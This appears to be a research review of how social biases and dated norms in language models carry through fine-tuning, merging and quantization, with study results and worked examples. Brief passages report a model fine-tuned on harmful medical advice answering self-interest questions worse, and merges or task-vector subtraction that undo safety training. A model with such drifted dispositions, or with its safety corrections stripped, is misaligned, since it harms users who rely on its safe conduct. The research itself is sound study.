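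A more direct method is to count errors on the task itself, such as how often a hiring tool rejects qualified women compared with qualified men. AVID (2022), a database of problems in AI systems, records gender bias in BERT on two tests. HONEST counts hurtful sentence completions, and WinoBias tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about professions to work out whom a pronoun refers to.

Researchers call measures of the model itself intrinsic and measures of its performance on a task extrinsic. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) notes that the distinction has become less clear because a modern model can perform many tasks without separate training. The distinction still matters for BERT, which people usually fine-tune before using.

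Before 2025, researchers repeatedly found that intrinsic scores predicted errors in use poorly. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared WEAT scores with bias in interpreting pronouns and detecting hate speech. It found no reliable relationship and recommended testing the application directly. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) examined five language models fine-tuned to predict people's occupations from their biographies. One variant of WEAT tracked the resulting bias closely, but CrowS-Pairs, a popular set of paired sentences, tracked it less well.

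Part of the problem was that the tests used different words. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an intrinsic measure matched the bias in occupation predictions when researchers calculated both from the same biographies, but explained only 2.5% of the variation when they used different texts. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the 2020 comparison with matching words. WEAT then predicted errors with pronouns fairly well, but still predicted almost nothing about hate speech detection. That study covered word embeddings older than BERT, so its results may not apply to newer models.

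An association measured in the base model may have no effect on the fine-tuned model's task. A spam classifier's final layer can give no weight to a link between "engineer" and "he" that doesn't help identify spam. The classifier can also learn a new bias from its fine-tuning examples, and no test of the base model would detect that bias.

Later work found large differences between tasks within the same models. *GenderBench* (2025) tested 12 models and found the most gender bias in creative writing. The models did well on most decision-making tests, with exceptions such as GPT-4 on a hiring test. According to *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), the models also tended to favour women over men. A test designed only to find bias against women could miss that tendency.

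The 2025 study found much the same pattern of bias in all the models it tested, while the 2026 study found large differences among ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. The results may differ partly because the 2026 study used only two kinds of task, matching stereotyped phrases to a gender and judging moral dilemmas.

Small changes to a test can also alter the result. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), telling a story from another person's perspective changed 21% to 27% of models' verdicts on who was in the wrong. Changes meant to push the verdict in one direction altered 9% to 12%.

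A model's behavior also depends on its settings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a Qwen model fine-tuned on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like a version trained only on good advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the desired answer to questions about self-interest 30 percentage points less often than that version did.

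### The same questions for successive generations

A direct way to measure how dated a model's norms are would be to compare its answers with the answers people gave to the same questions in several different years. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) comes close by comparing models' answers with seven rounds of the World Values Survey, which began in 1981. If an old model's answers matched an early round better than the latest one, that would be good evidence of dated norms. Most other studies compare newer models with older ones, or with a single group of people.

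In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three generations each of the open-weight Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma chat models. They used 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, and presented each question in three ways. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance, and 47.5% of the changes were for the worse.

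On BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes to answer questions, Qwen1.5 scored 40.7%, Qwen2 scored 65.0% and Qwen2.5 fell back to 43.0%. Fan and colleagues adapted most of the tests for chat models, so their scores aren't comparable with other published scores. Because the generations also differ in training data and sometimes in size, a change in score can't be attributed to newer text.

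A model's values can also shift abruptly between versions. *Value Portrait* (2025) compared the September 2024 and January 2025 versions of Mistral Small. The score for benevolence, or concern for the people around one, rose from −0.22 to 0.92, and the score for self-direction rose from −0.38 to 0.60. Three versions of GPT-4o, by contrast, differed very little. Four months is too short for society's values to have changed that much, so Mistral's training choices are the more likely cause.

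Newer models don't necessarily move closer to people's views. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. For most companies, the larger and more capable models gave ratings further from the average American's. They treated disloyalty and disobedience as less serious, and harm and unfairness as more serious.

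The American ratings come from a study published in 2015, so they may be out of date themselves. If Americans now care less about obedience than they did then, some of the newer models could be closer to current opinion than they appear in the results. Kirgis also can't separate the effect of a model's age from the effect of its size.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 106 models, each given 150,000 queries, with those of about 95,000 people surveyed between 2017 and 2022. Answers became more consistent from GPT-2 to GPT-5, and Qwen and Llama showed a similar pattern. GPT-2 follows instructions poorly, so its scattered answers may reflect confusion more than varied values.

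In their figures, the newer GPT and Qwen models were closer to the worldwide mean than the older ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo was 1.079 from the mean on their scale and GPT-5 was 0.974, while Qwen2.5-7B was 0.909 away and Qwen3-8B was 0.764. On average, a person was 0.527 away. These results don't show newer models moving steadily away from people, which differs from the trend Kirgis found, but the studies used different questions and compared the models with different populations.

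Stereotypes have persisted in newer models. *AfriStereo* (2025) measured how often models prefer a stereotype about Africans to its opposite, with 0.5 indicating no preference. GPT-2 Large, from 2019, scored 0.69, while Llama 3.2 3B, from 2024, scored 0.78. Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B both scored 0.71, the same as the older GPT-Neo.

Image generators show a similar lack of progress. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) tested four generations of Stable Diffusion on pictures of people in different occupations, with 2,000 images from each. The stereotype score rose from 28.9 for version 1.5 to 31.5 for version 2.1 and 32.5 for SDXL, then fell to 29.1 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. SDXL, one of the most widely used versions, was the most biased. Men appeared in 81% of its pictures, compared with 77% for version 1.5.

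Replacing an old model with a newer one can therefore improve the handling of recent words without reducing stereotypes. These comparisons provide little evidence about the most downloaded old models, because BERT-type models can't answer a survey the way a chatbot can, and GPT-2 is about the oldest model in any of the comparisons.

### Whether search and sorting involve norms

The most downloaded old models mainly search and sort text, so many of their uses don't call for moral judgements. A model that finds duplicate article titles, groups error messages or retrieves a page from a printer manual might contain plenty of prejudice that never affects the results.

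A moderation label is a judgement about acceptable wording, and a comment stays up or comes down depending on what the classifier was trained to label abusive. Sentiment scores look more neutral, but they can also affect how a company treats people. If a hotel chain used the DistilBERT classifier to find unhappy guests, a neutral message that mentioned Afghanistan might get a faster reply than one that mentioned France.

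When a model matches people to jobs, a small difference in similarity can have a large effect. Suppose an embedding model ranks 1,000 CVs for a vacancy, with similarity scores spread evenly between 0.55 and 0.65. There are then 10,000 CVs per unit of similarity. If mentioning a women's chess club lowers a CV's score by 0.005, the CV drops by:

10,000 × 0.005 = 50 places

Suppose a candidate who would have ranked 40th drops to 90th. A recruiter who reads only the first 50 CVs will not see hers. The experiments in which models predicted occupations from biographies are only indirect evidence that such drops happen, because those models did not rank candidates. A recruiter who uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2 would need to test it on real CVs, for example by changing only the name or pronouns in a few hundred of them and checking how far each one moves in the ranking.

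An embedding can also contain moral associations that the user did not ask for. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research in which the way language models arranged texts internally partly matched people's ideas of right and wrong. A similarity score combines many features of a text, so these associations could affect a ranking, but the weak link between WEAT and hate speech detection is a reason not to assume they do.

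Other apparently neutral tasks, such as summarizing, can also involve norms. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* examined summaries of laws, speeches and philosophical works by a 2021 version of GPT-3, and found that the summaries often changed the values expressed in the originals. A search engine that only returns passages wouldn't rewrite them, although its ranking still determines which ones a reader sees first.

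## What a fine-tuned model keeps from its base model

A fine-tuned model often keeps its base model's defaults where the new training data don't address them, but data that directly address a default can largely replace it. Researchers disagreed about this for several years, partly because they tested different kinds of models with very different amounts of data.

### Separating the base model from the data

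A descendant's bias can come from its base model or from the data used to fine-tune it. A regression separates the two:

bias of fine-tuned model = a + b × bias of base model + c × bias of fine-tuning data

Here a is a constant, and b is how much the fine-tuned model's bias rises when the base model's bias rises by one point and the data stay the same. If b is 0, the base model's bias has no effect, and if b is 1, the fine-tuned model inherits it in full. The coefficient c measures the effect of the data in the same way.

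Suppose researchers fine-tune two base models on two datasets and measure the bias of the four resulting models:

| | Data with a bias of 10 | Data with a bias of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with a bias of 10 | 8 | 20 |
| Base model with a bias of 30 | 12 | 24 |

Switching to the more biased base model adds 4 points to the result. The base models are 20 points apart, so b is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2. Switching to the more biased data adds 12 points, so c is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6. In this invented case, the data matter three times as much as the base model.

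Studies usually measure the two biases in different units, such as a gap in probabilities for the base model and a share of biographies for the fine-tuning data. The coefficients then can't be compared directly, so researchers have to estimate the effect of a typical change in each bias.

The two biases also tend to occur together. Web pages that link nurses with women may be in both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data. A study that compared only base models and their descendants would then find a correlation even if b were zero.

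If b is high, an old checkpoint's norms would persist however recent the fine-tuning data are. If c is high, new data could update an old model's norms, but old data could also make a new model's norms dated. The film reviews used to fine-tune Hugging Face's default sentiment classifier, for example, date from 2005.

### Image classifiers

Much of the early evidence for inheritance comes from models that classify images. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, start with a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. Each training example changes a feature's weight in proportion to:

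(prediction − correct label) × value of the feature

If a feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, its weight never changes. A linear sentiment classifier with a large negative weight for the word "Afghanistan" would keep that exact weight after fine-tuning on 5,000 hotel reviews that never mention the country.

A neural network is more complicated, because the same weights help to process many features. To test whether biases also persist there, the researchers added a yellow square to some of the dog photos in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. They trained a model on the collection, then fine-tuned it on other images that had no squares. Adding a square to a test image still caused mistakes after fine-tuning. The effect was weaker when fine-tuning could change every layer than when it changed only the last one.

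They then tried to remove the bias by adding squares to the fine-tuning images at random, so that a square no longer predicted anything. This worked when they fine-tuned every layer, but not fully when they fine-tuned only the last one.

More ordinary biases also persisted. Salman and colleagues trained a model to judge age from photos in which most of the men were old and most of the women young. They then fine-tuned it on photos of women only, half old and half young, and it remained more likely to call a man old than a woman. When they instead used equal numbers of men and women, balanced between old and young, the bias persisted if they updated only the model's last layer.

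In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023), Wang and Russakovsky found that fine-tuned models inherited bias less often and that the bias was easier to undo. They trained one base model to tell men from women and three others to recognise hats, bangs or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each on 1,024 photos to detect one of 11 features, such as earrings, and compared false positives for women and men. Starting from the gender model made the fine-tuned model more biased for four of the features but not for the other seven.

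The base model's bias was more likely to persist when the feature was harder to see than the person's gender, or when the fine-tuning photos linked the feature strongly with gender. More fine-tuning photos helped to overwrite the bias. The choice of base model stopped mattering at about 512 photos for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Changing the mix of photos also helped. In one case, raising the share of women among the examples of a feature from 20% to 30% cut the bias almost in half without changing accuracy.

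Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more inheritance because they froze most of the model's layers. That explains only part of the difference, since Salman's team also found some inheritance when every layer could change. But both teams agree that a fully trainable model can lose a bias if the fine-tuning data contain enough examples against it.

### Text classifiers and the warning on BERT's card

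Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found that a fine-tuned model inherited little bias from its base model in one common text task. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 Facebook model with essentially the same architecture as BERT, to identify people's occupations from about 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. They measured bias by comparing how often the classifier got the occupation right for women and for men.

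In one study, before fine-tuning a base model into a classifier, researchers added random noise to its word embeddings, applied a debiasing method, or replaced all its weights with random numbers, which amounts to skipping pretraining. These changes greatly altered the base model's bias but hardly affected the classifier's. Across occupations, the biases of classifiers with and without pretraining had a correlation of 0.93. Even when the base model had been debiased, the classifier was 1.3 times as likely to correctly identify the occupation of a male surgeon as that of a female surgeon.

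The researchers also fine-tuned RoBERTa to flag toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Here they measured how often it wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned groups of people. Their regressions gave these estimates:

| Task | Change | Effect on the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 0.3 less bias in the base model, about what debiasing achieved for nurses | 0.5% change in the ratio of women's to men's accuracy |
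| Occupations | 10% more biographies of women in the data | 6.5% rise in the same ratio |
| Toxic comments | 0.1 more negative sentiment towards a group in the base model | 3.7% more false alarms |
| Toxic comments | 10% more toxic mentions of the group in the data | 6.3% more false alarms |

The base model hardly matters for occupations, but for toxic comments, a typical change in the base model has more than half the effect of the change in the data.

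Another experiment on toxic comments is good evidence of inheritance. The researchers deleted every comment that mentioned terms such as "gay" or "Muslim" from the fine-tuning data. The correlation between the classifier's new pattern of false alarms and its original one fell to 0.09 without pretraining but was still 0.93 with it. RoBERTa had probably learned from the web that some of these words often appear in insults, and the fine-tuning data no longer contained anything to correct this. Deleting sensitive words from the fine-tuning data may therefore leave the base model's associations in place.

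BERT's model card warns that the base model's bias will also affect all its fine-tuned versions. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) came close to testing this by repeating most of the RoBERTa experiments on BERT. The fine-tuning data again mattered more than the base model for both tasks. Balancing the number of men and women in each occupation made little difference, because other words in the biographies still revealed gender. Deleting the 75 words that BERT associated most closely with "he" or "she" reduced the bias for every occupation.

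Their toxicity classifier, however, labeled the single word "gay" as toxic. As with RoBERTa, deleting all mentions of such words from the data reduced the bias only in a model without pretraining. The warning on BERT's card is therefore reasonable for toxicity classifiers but overstated for occupation classifiers. People use BERT for many more tasks than these two, and neither measures the effect of its tendency to complete a sentence about a woman's job with "maid". The warning is a good reason to test a fine-tuned version for bias, but the result can't be predicted from it.

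A fine-tuned model might also inherit a correction for bias from its base model. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Jin, Barbieri and colleagues trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech, with a penalty for relying on words such as "Muslim". They then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it on new examples, this time without the penalty. The resulting model scored 10.0 on a measure of how unevenly false alarms affected different groups, compared with 17.7 for a model never trained with the penalty. Using the penalty directly in a single round of fine-tuning reduced the score to 4.8.

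So part of the correction survived, unlike in Steed and colleagues' experiments. They had changed the base model's word embeddings before it learned any task, whereas Jin and colleagues had taught the whole network to rely less on certain words in a task much like the final one. A correction can also fade, as Zhang and Zhou (2024) found in a small experiment with income data in *Bias Mitigation in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Fairness and Efficiency*. A model trained to treat men and women alike began to treat them differently again after fine-tuning.

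### Why the early results differ

The results are easier to reconcile when arranged by what the fine-tuning data contained:

| Fine-tuning data | What remained from the base model |
|---|---|
| Images without yellow squares (Salman and colleagues) | the bias, though less of it when all layers could change |
| Images with squares added at random (Salman and colleagues) | the bias, but only when most layers were frozen |
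| 1,024 photos of faces (Wang and Russakovsky) | the bias, for 4 of 11 features |
| About 400,000 biographies (Steed and colleagues) | very little |
| Comments with all mentions of certain groups deleted (Steed and colleagues) | most of the pattern of bias |
| New examples of hate speech (Jin and colleagues) | part of an earlier correction |

In most rows, the base model's bias persists if the new data contain nothing relevant to it, and weakens or disappears if they contain many relevant examples. The amount of data matters too. The set of biographies was nearly 400 times as large as the usual set of faces, so fine-tuning on it could change the model far more.

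The kind of bias may also explain some of the difference. A yellow square is a single, conspicuous cue that the researchers planted in the base model and could keep out of the fine-tuning data. Links between gender and jobs occur in almost any large collection of biographies, so a classifier can learn them from its fine-tuning data without inheriting them from the base model. Whether the model handles images or text probably matters less, though none of these studies ran the same experiment on both.

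### Chat models

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model by first training it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then training it on comparisons between better and worse answers (preference optimization). Recent studies have tried to determine how much of a chat model's behaviour comes from this training and how much from pretraining.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a two-by-two design like the one in the invented example. They fine-tuned each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on its own usual set of instructions and, separately, on the other's, repeating each combination three times. They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases. One test measures whether a model suggests allocating more money after the question mentions "more than 74%".

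Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. The comparison used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are more distinct. Grouping the models by base scored 0.104, grouping them by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and grouping them at random scored 0.014. Even a score of 0.104 indicates a lot of overlap between the groups.

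OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, which could explain some of the result. But the same pattern appeared among published third-party fine-tunes of Llama 2 and Mistral. Those two models are similar in size and type, so pretraining is a more likely explanation there.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models and asked them 550 questions about 11 subjects, including abortion and immigration. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the position in question.

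The choice of fine-tuning data had a large effect. WildChat is a dataset of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, and 72.3% of its relevant examples were neutral. Training on it raised a small Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca is a dataset of machine-written instructions and answers, and 67% of its relevant examples were supportive. Training on Alpaca raised the same model's average probability of a supportive answer by 15 points and hardly changed the probability of a neutral one.

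Preference optimization then changed these positions very little. In the standard datasets, the better and worse answers mostly differed in style and took similar positions. When the researchers built a dataset in which the two answers took opposite sides, one common method moved the models' positions substantially. Another barely moved them, because it penalises large departures from the starting model.

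The two studies are compatible. Bhatia and colleagues measured the effect of the fine-tuning data and left pretraining's share for later work, so their results don't show that this share is small. The studies also tested different behaviours. Conversation data contain many answers that take a position on public issues, or carefully avoid taking one, but probably few that teach a model to ignore an irrelevant number in a question. As with the classifiers, fine-tuning had the most effect on behaviours that its data covered.

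In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues studied reward models, which score possible answers and help developers train chat models. They kept the fine-tuning data the same and changed only the base model. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, reward models built on Meta's Llama tended to give words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", higher scores than those built on Google's Gemma did. The Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The base models differed in the same way.

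The researchers then trained new reward models from both bases on identical data. With 77,000 comparisons between answers, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With about 100,000 or more comparisons from another dataset, it mostly disappeared. The same amount did not close the gap between Qwen-based models and the others. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method deliberately preserved more of the base model.

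Neither preference is a dated norm, but the result matters for old models because b seems to shrink as the amount of fine-tuning data grows. If a hobbyist fine-tunes an old chat model on a few thousand examples, it will probably keep more of its base model's values than if a company fine-tunes it on hundreds of thousands.

### Replacing an opinion the model already has

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the starting model's opinions and the opinions in the new data. They used 200 American survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. First they trained eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each on a different mixture of these answers, from all Republican to all Democratic. They then trained each version again on each of the eleven mixtures, giving 121 combinations per training method.

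With a second round of supervised fine-tuning, the starting opinions hardly mattered. Every version reached an even balance between the parties when Democratic answers made up somewhere between 40% and 60% of the new data. In the regression, b was close to zero.

With direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on pairs of answers, balanced data instead left each version close to where it had started, so b was high. A strongly Republican version needed data with a clear majority of Democratic answers to become balanced. When the training included a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, some versions did not become balanced with any of the mixtures.

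Supervised fine-tuning was the most reliable way to remove an old preference, but it also exaggerated any imbalance in the new data. If 70% of the examples had the Democratic answer, the model gave that answer more than 70% of the time. Someone who updates an old model with slightly one-sided data could therefore replace its old preference with a different, stronger one.

Opinions that had replaced earlier ones were also less stable. The researchers took models that had already been through three stages of training and trained them further on the other party's answers. Models that had been Democratic from the start switched sides on 28% of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer. Models that had begun as Republican and later become Democratic switched on 83%. After only two stages of training, the rates were much closer, at 26% and 37%. Two models that give the same answers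 can therefore react differently to further fine-tuning, which matters when descendants are themselves fine-tuned.

Replacing a default may be harder than these experiments suggest. The researchers created the original opinions through fine-tuning, then tried to change them using rephrased versions of the same questions. A norm could well be harder to remove if the model learned it from billions of words of pretraining text and it affects many kinds of answers.

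### Models trained only on code or medicine

Many descendants specialise in a subject such as programming or medicine. A programming model's fine-tuning data may contain thousands of programs but nothing about whether an engineer is likely to be a man. If the pattern in the classifier studies holds, such a model should keep most of its base model's social defaults. Similarly, an old model fine-tuned on this year's medical papers could give current information about drugs while still reflecting dated assumptions about families.

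But fine-tuning data can change defaults that seem unrelated to it. Training on WildChat and Alpaca, which were meant to teach models to follow instructions, changed the models' positions on immigration. The Qwen model trained on mostly harmful medical advice also gave different answers about its self-interest. Medical text usually contains social content, since case notes describe patients' sex, age and habits.

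One default can also change without the others. When Liu and colleagues trained models on one party's opinions, the models' scores on three tests of social bias didn't change in any consistent direction. So a good result on one test doesn't mean a specialised model has lost its other inherited defaults.

To check what a fine-tuned model keeps, a tester can give it and its base model the same questions. Suppose the test uses 300 pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" and "she". The base model treats the two sentences differently in 90 pairs, and a fine-tune for programming does so in 84, of which 80 are the same pairs. The fine-tune has kept 80 of the 90 differences, or 89%, and added four. The totals of 90 and 84 alone would not show this overlap.

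The match alone doesn't prove inheritance, because the fine-tuning data could have taught the same assumptions. The tester could check this by fine-tuning an unrelated base model on the same data. If that model doesn't treat the same 80 pairs differently, the original base model is the likelier source.

This test makes most sense for models that write text, rank people or judge what they say. A classifier that only labels code as safe or unsafe may have inherited many assumptions about men and women, but they have few ways to affect its labels.

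### Whether related models make the same mistakes

If descendants inherit their ancestor's defaults, they may also fail the same people. Suppose three companies use different hiring tools, and each tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three reject the same qualified person is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

If all three tools make exactly the same errors, someone who applies to all three companies has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrongly rejected by every one. That is a hundred times the chance if the errors were independent, although each tool is just as accurate.

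*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that systems that shared training data reliably produced more similar outcomes for the same people. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so choosing models without a common ancestor doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

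In experiments by Itzhak and colleagues, models fine-tuned from the same base model resembled each other, including fine-tunes that other people had published. Christian and colleagues report that the base model explained 27% of the variation in how differently ten reward models ranked words, so most of it had other causes. In the occupation experiment by Steed and colleagues, models with and without pretraining had almost the same pattern of bias because they had learned from the same biographies.

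Most of these comparisons concern average patterns. Two toxicity classifiers can wrongly flag the same share of comments about Muslims without flagging the same comments. To find out whether several descendants of BERT reject the same applicants, a researcher would have to give them the same CVs and compare their decisions on each one.

### Following a default from one generation to the next

The most direct evidence of inheritance would come from tracking one default from an old base model to its fine-tunes, and then to models fine-tuned from those. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) did something similar with Olmo 3 7B in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*. The model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published its weights after pretraining and after each of three later stages.

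The researchers used 4,442 requests that left the choice open, such as naming a random popular butterfly. They made each request 30 times on its own and then in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. After supervised fine-tuning, the model answered "Monarch" every time to the plain request and in 93% of the everyday situations, which they call a deep bias. When asked for a random number, it answered "42" 73% of the time to the plain request but only 13% of the time in everyday situations, so that bias is shallow.

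| Stage | Requests with a deep bias | Requests with a shallow bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| Final model | 12.6% | 38.9% |

The share of deep biases hardly changed, while the share of shallow ones grew almost fivefold. Deep biases were more likely to date from pretraining. Among the deepest ones after supervised fine-tuning, 62.3% favoured the same answer as the pretrained model, compared with 20.7% of the shallowest. More than a third of the deepest still favoured a different answer, so many individual defaults can change even when the overall share is stable.

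Vo and colleagues conclude that deep biases are harder to remove than shallow ones. Extra training for more varied answers reduced the share of deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and the share of shallow ones by 10.3. But deep biases were rarer to begin with. If the starting shares were 10.8% and 25.0%, as in the table, the training removed about two fifths of each kind. Changing the prompt instead reduced the shares by 1.6 and 5.8 points, so deep biases fell less even relative to their starting share.

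Butterflies and numbers have little to do with social norms, and the four Olmo models are a single line from one developer. On Hugging Face, one base model may have hundreds of fine-tunes, made by people with different data and purposes. The finding that a Mistral model's closest relatives help predict its TruthfulQA score suggests that models in such families share behaviors, but it doesn't show how any particular behavior passed from a parent model to its fine-tunes.

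A fuller study could test one dated default, such as the spelling "Kiev", in an old text generator, its direct fine-tunes and their descendants. It would also need to fine-tune a newer base model on the same data, to distinguish descendants that inherited the spelling from those that learned it from the fine-tuning data. BERT's family would be harder to study this way, because a spam filter and a sentiment classifier output different labels and can't be compared on the same test.

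## What merging, quantization and distillation pass on

Merging and quantization usually preserve a model's dated norms because, unlike fine-tuning, they add no new data that could overwrite them. Both can still change a model's answers in borderline cases. In distillation, a new model can pick up an old one's preferences even from outputs that seem unrelated to those preferences.

### Averaging the weights

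For two parents, A and B, the weighted average behind most merges is:

merged weight = α × A's weight + (1 − α) × B's weight

Here α is A's share. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, worked instead with the changes that fine-tuning makes to a base model, which they call a task vector:

task vector = fine-tuned weights − base weights

People can add several task vectors to the same base, scale them, or subtract them. Suppose a model has only two weights:

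| Model | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Fine-tune A | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Fine-tune B | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Average of A and B | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Base plus both task vectors | 1.8 | 4.0 |

The task vectors are (0.6, 0) and (0.2, 0). Neither fine-tune changed the second weight, so it stays at 4.0 whatever the merge proportions.

A real default depends on many weights, and fine-tuning changes nearly all of them a little, so the example doesn't prove that shared defaults survive. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) offers better evidence that they do. When two task vectors are added to a base model, the merged model's internal features are roughly the sum of the features each vector produces alone. If both parents place "nurse" close to "she", the merged model probably will too.

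Averaging weights works only if the parents started from the same checkpoint. Networks trained separately may store similar abilities in different neurons. If one model's first neuron responds to French and its second to numbers, and another model has them the other way round, averaging produces two neurons that respond weakly to both. The parents of an ordinary merge have therefore had the same pretraining, and if they all kept a default from it, none of them contributes a conflicting one to the average.

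People can mix other developers' models into their own without having seen the training data. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned T5, Google's 2019 model, on four language tasks, then tried adding task vectors from 427 compatible checkpoints on Hugging Face. The best additions raised the average score slightly, from 78.1 to 78.6.

### Subtracting an unwanted default

Task vectors can also remove a default. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted that task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Fine-tuning the original model on harmless comments instead reduced the share only to 1.8%.

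Someone could try the same with a dated norm by fine-tuning an old model on text full of outdated usage and subtracting the result, but they would first have to know about the norm and collect examples of it. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also warns that subtracting too much often makes a model less fluent, while subtracting too little may leave the problem in place. Subtracting the changes that made a model safe can also make it unsafe again.

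### Bias tests on merged models

Early work on merging mostly measured the merged models' skills. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues tested several popular methods and found that merged models inherited unsafe behaviour as well as expertise from their parent models. To counter this, they included safety examples in the data used to choose the merging proportions.

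Later studies found that merging can also restore good behaviour. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, combined the task vector of a specialist model with that of a model trained to be safe. The resulting specialists were safer and still useful. *BYOL* (2026) adapted Google's Gemma 3 to Chichewa and Māori and merged the adapted models with the original chat model. The merged models scored close to the original on one test of social bias and two of toxicity, while the unmerged versions did worse. All three tests were in English, so they don't measure which norms the merged models apply in Chichewa or Māori.

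Mixing in an earlier model can also undo corrections. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended two chat models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, with their base models in different proportions. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on a toxicity test fell and then levelled off near the base model's score. The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. Results from two models on two tests can't establish that this always holds, and the comparison is little help to users who expect the chat model's behaviour. If a developer corrected a dated default only after pretraining, blending the base model back in could weaken the correction.

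### Rounding to a grid

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a grid. A 4-bit weight can take 16 values and an 8-bit weight 256. If the grid runs from −0.8 to just under 0.8, its steps are 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits:

| Original weight | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.41875 | 0.4 |
| −0.17 | −0.16875 | −0.2 |
| 0.08 | 0.08125 | 0.1 |
| −0.61 | −0.6125 | −0.6 |

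In practice, each small group of weights has its own grid, and many methods store some weights with more bits than the label suggests. One "2-bit" file in *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) averaged 2.8 bits per weight.

The errors partly cancel, but they can still change a model's answer when two options have similar probabilities. A tiny change can reverse the order if the model gives "can't tell" a probability of 0.34 and a stereotyped answer 0.33, but not if the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.02.

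*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with seven quantization settings. The table shows the results for one method, AWQ, on questions from the stereotype test BBQ that don't contain enough information to answer. A higher score means that the model relied more on stereotypes.

| Model | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
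| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 14B | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |

Llama's score more than tripled at 3 bits, and even the rise at 8 bits was statistically significant. Qwen's score hardly changed. Across the study, stronger quantization tended to make generated answers slightly more stereotyped and decisions slightly less fair.

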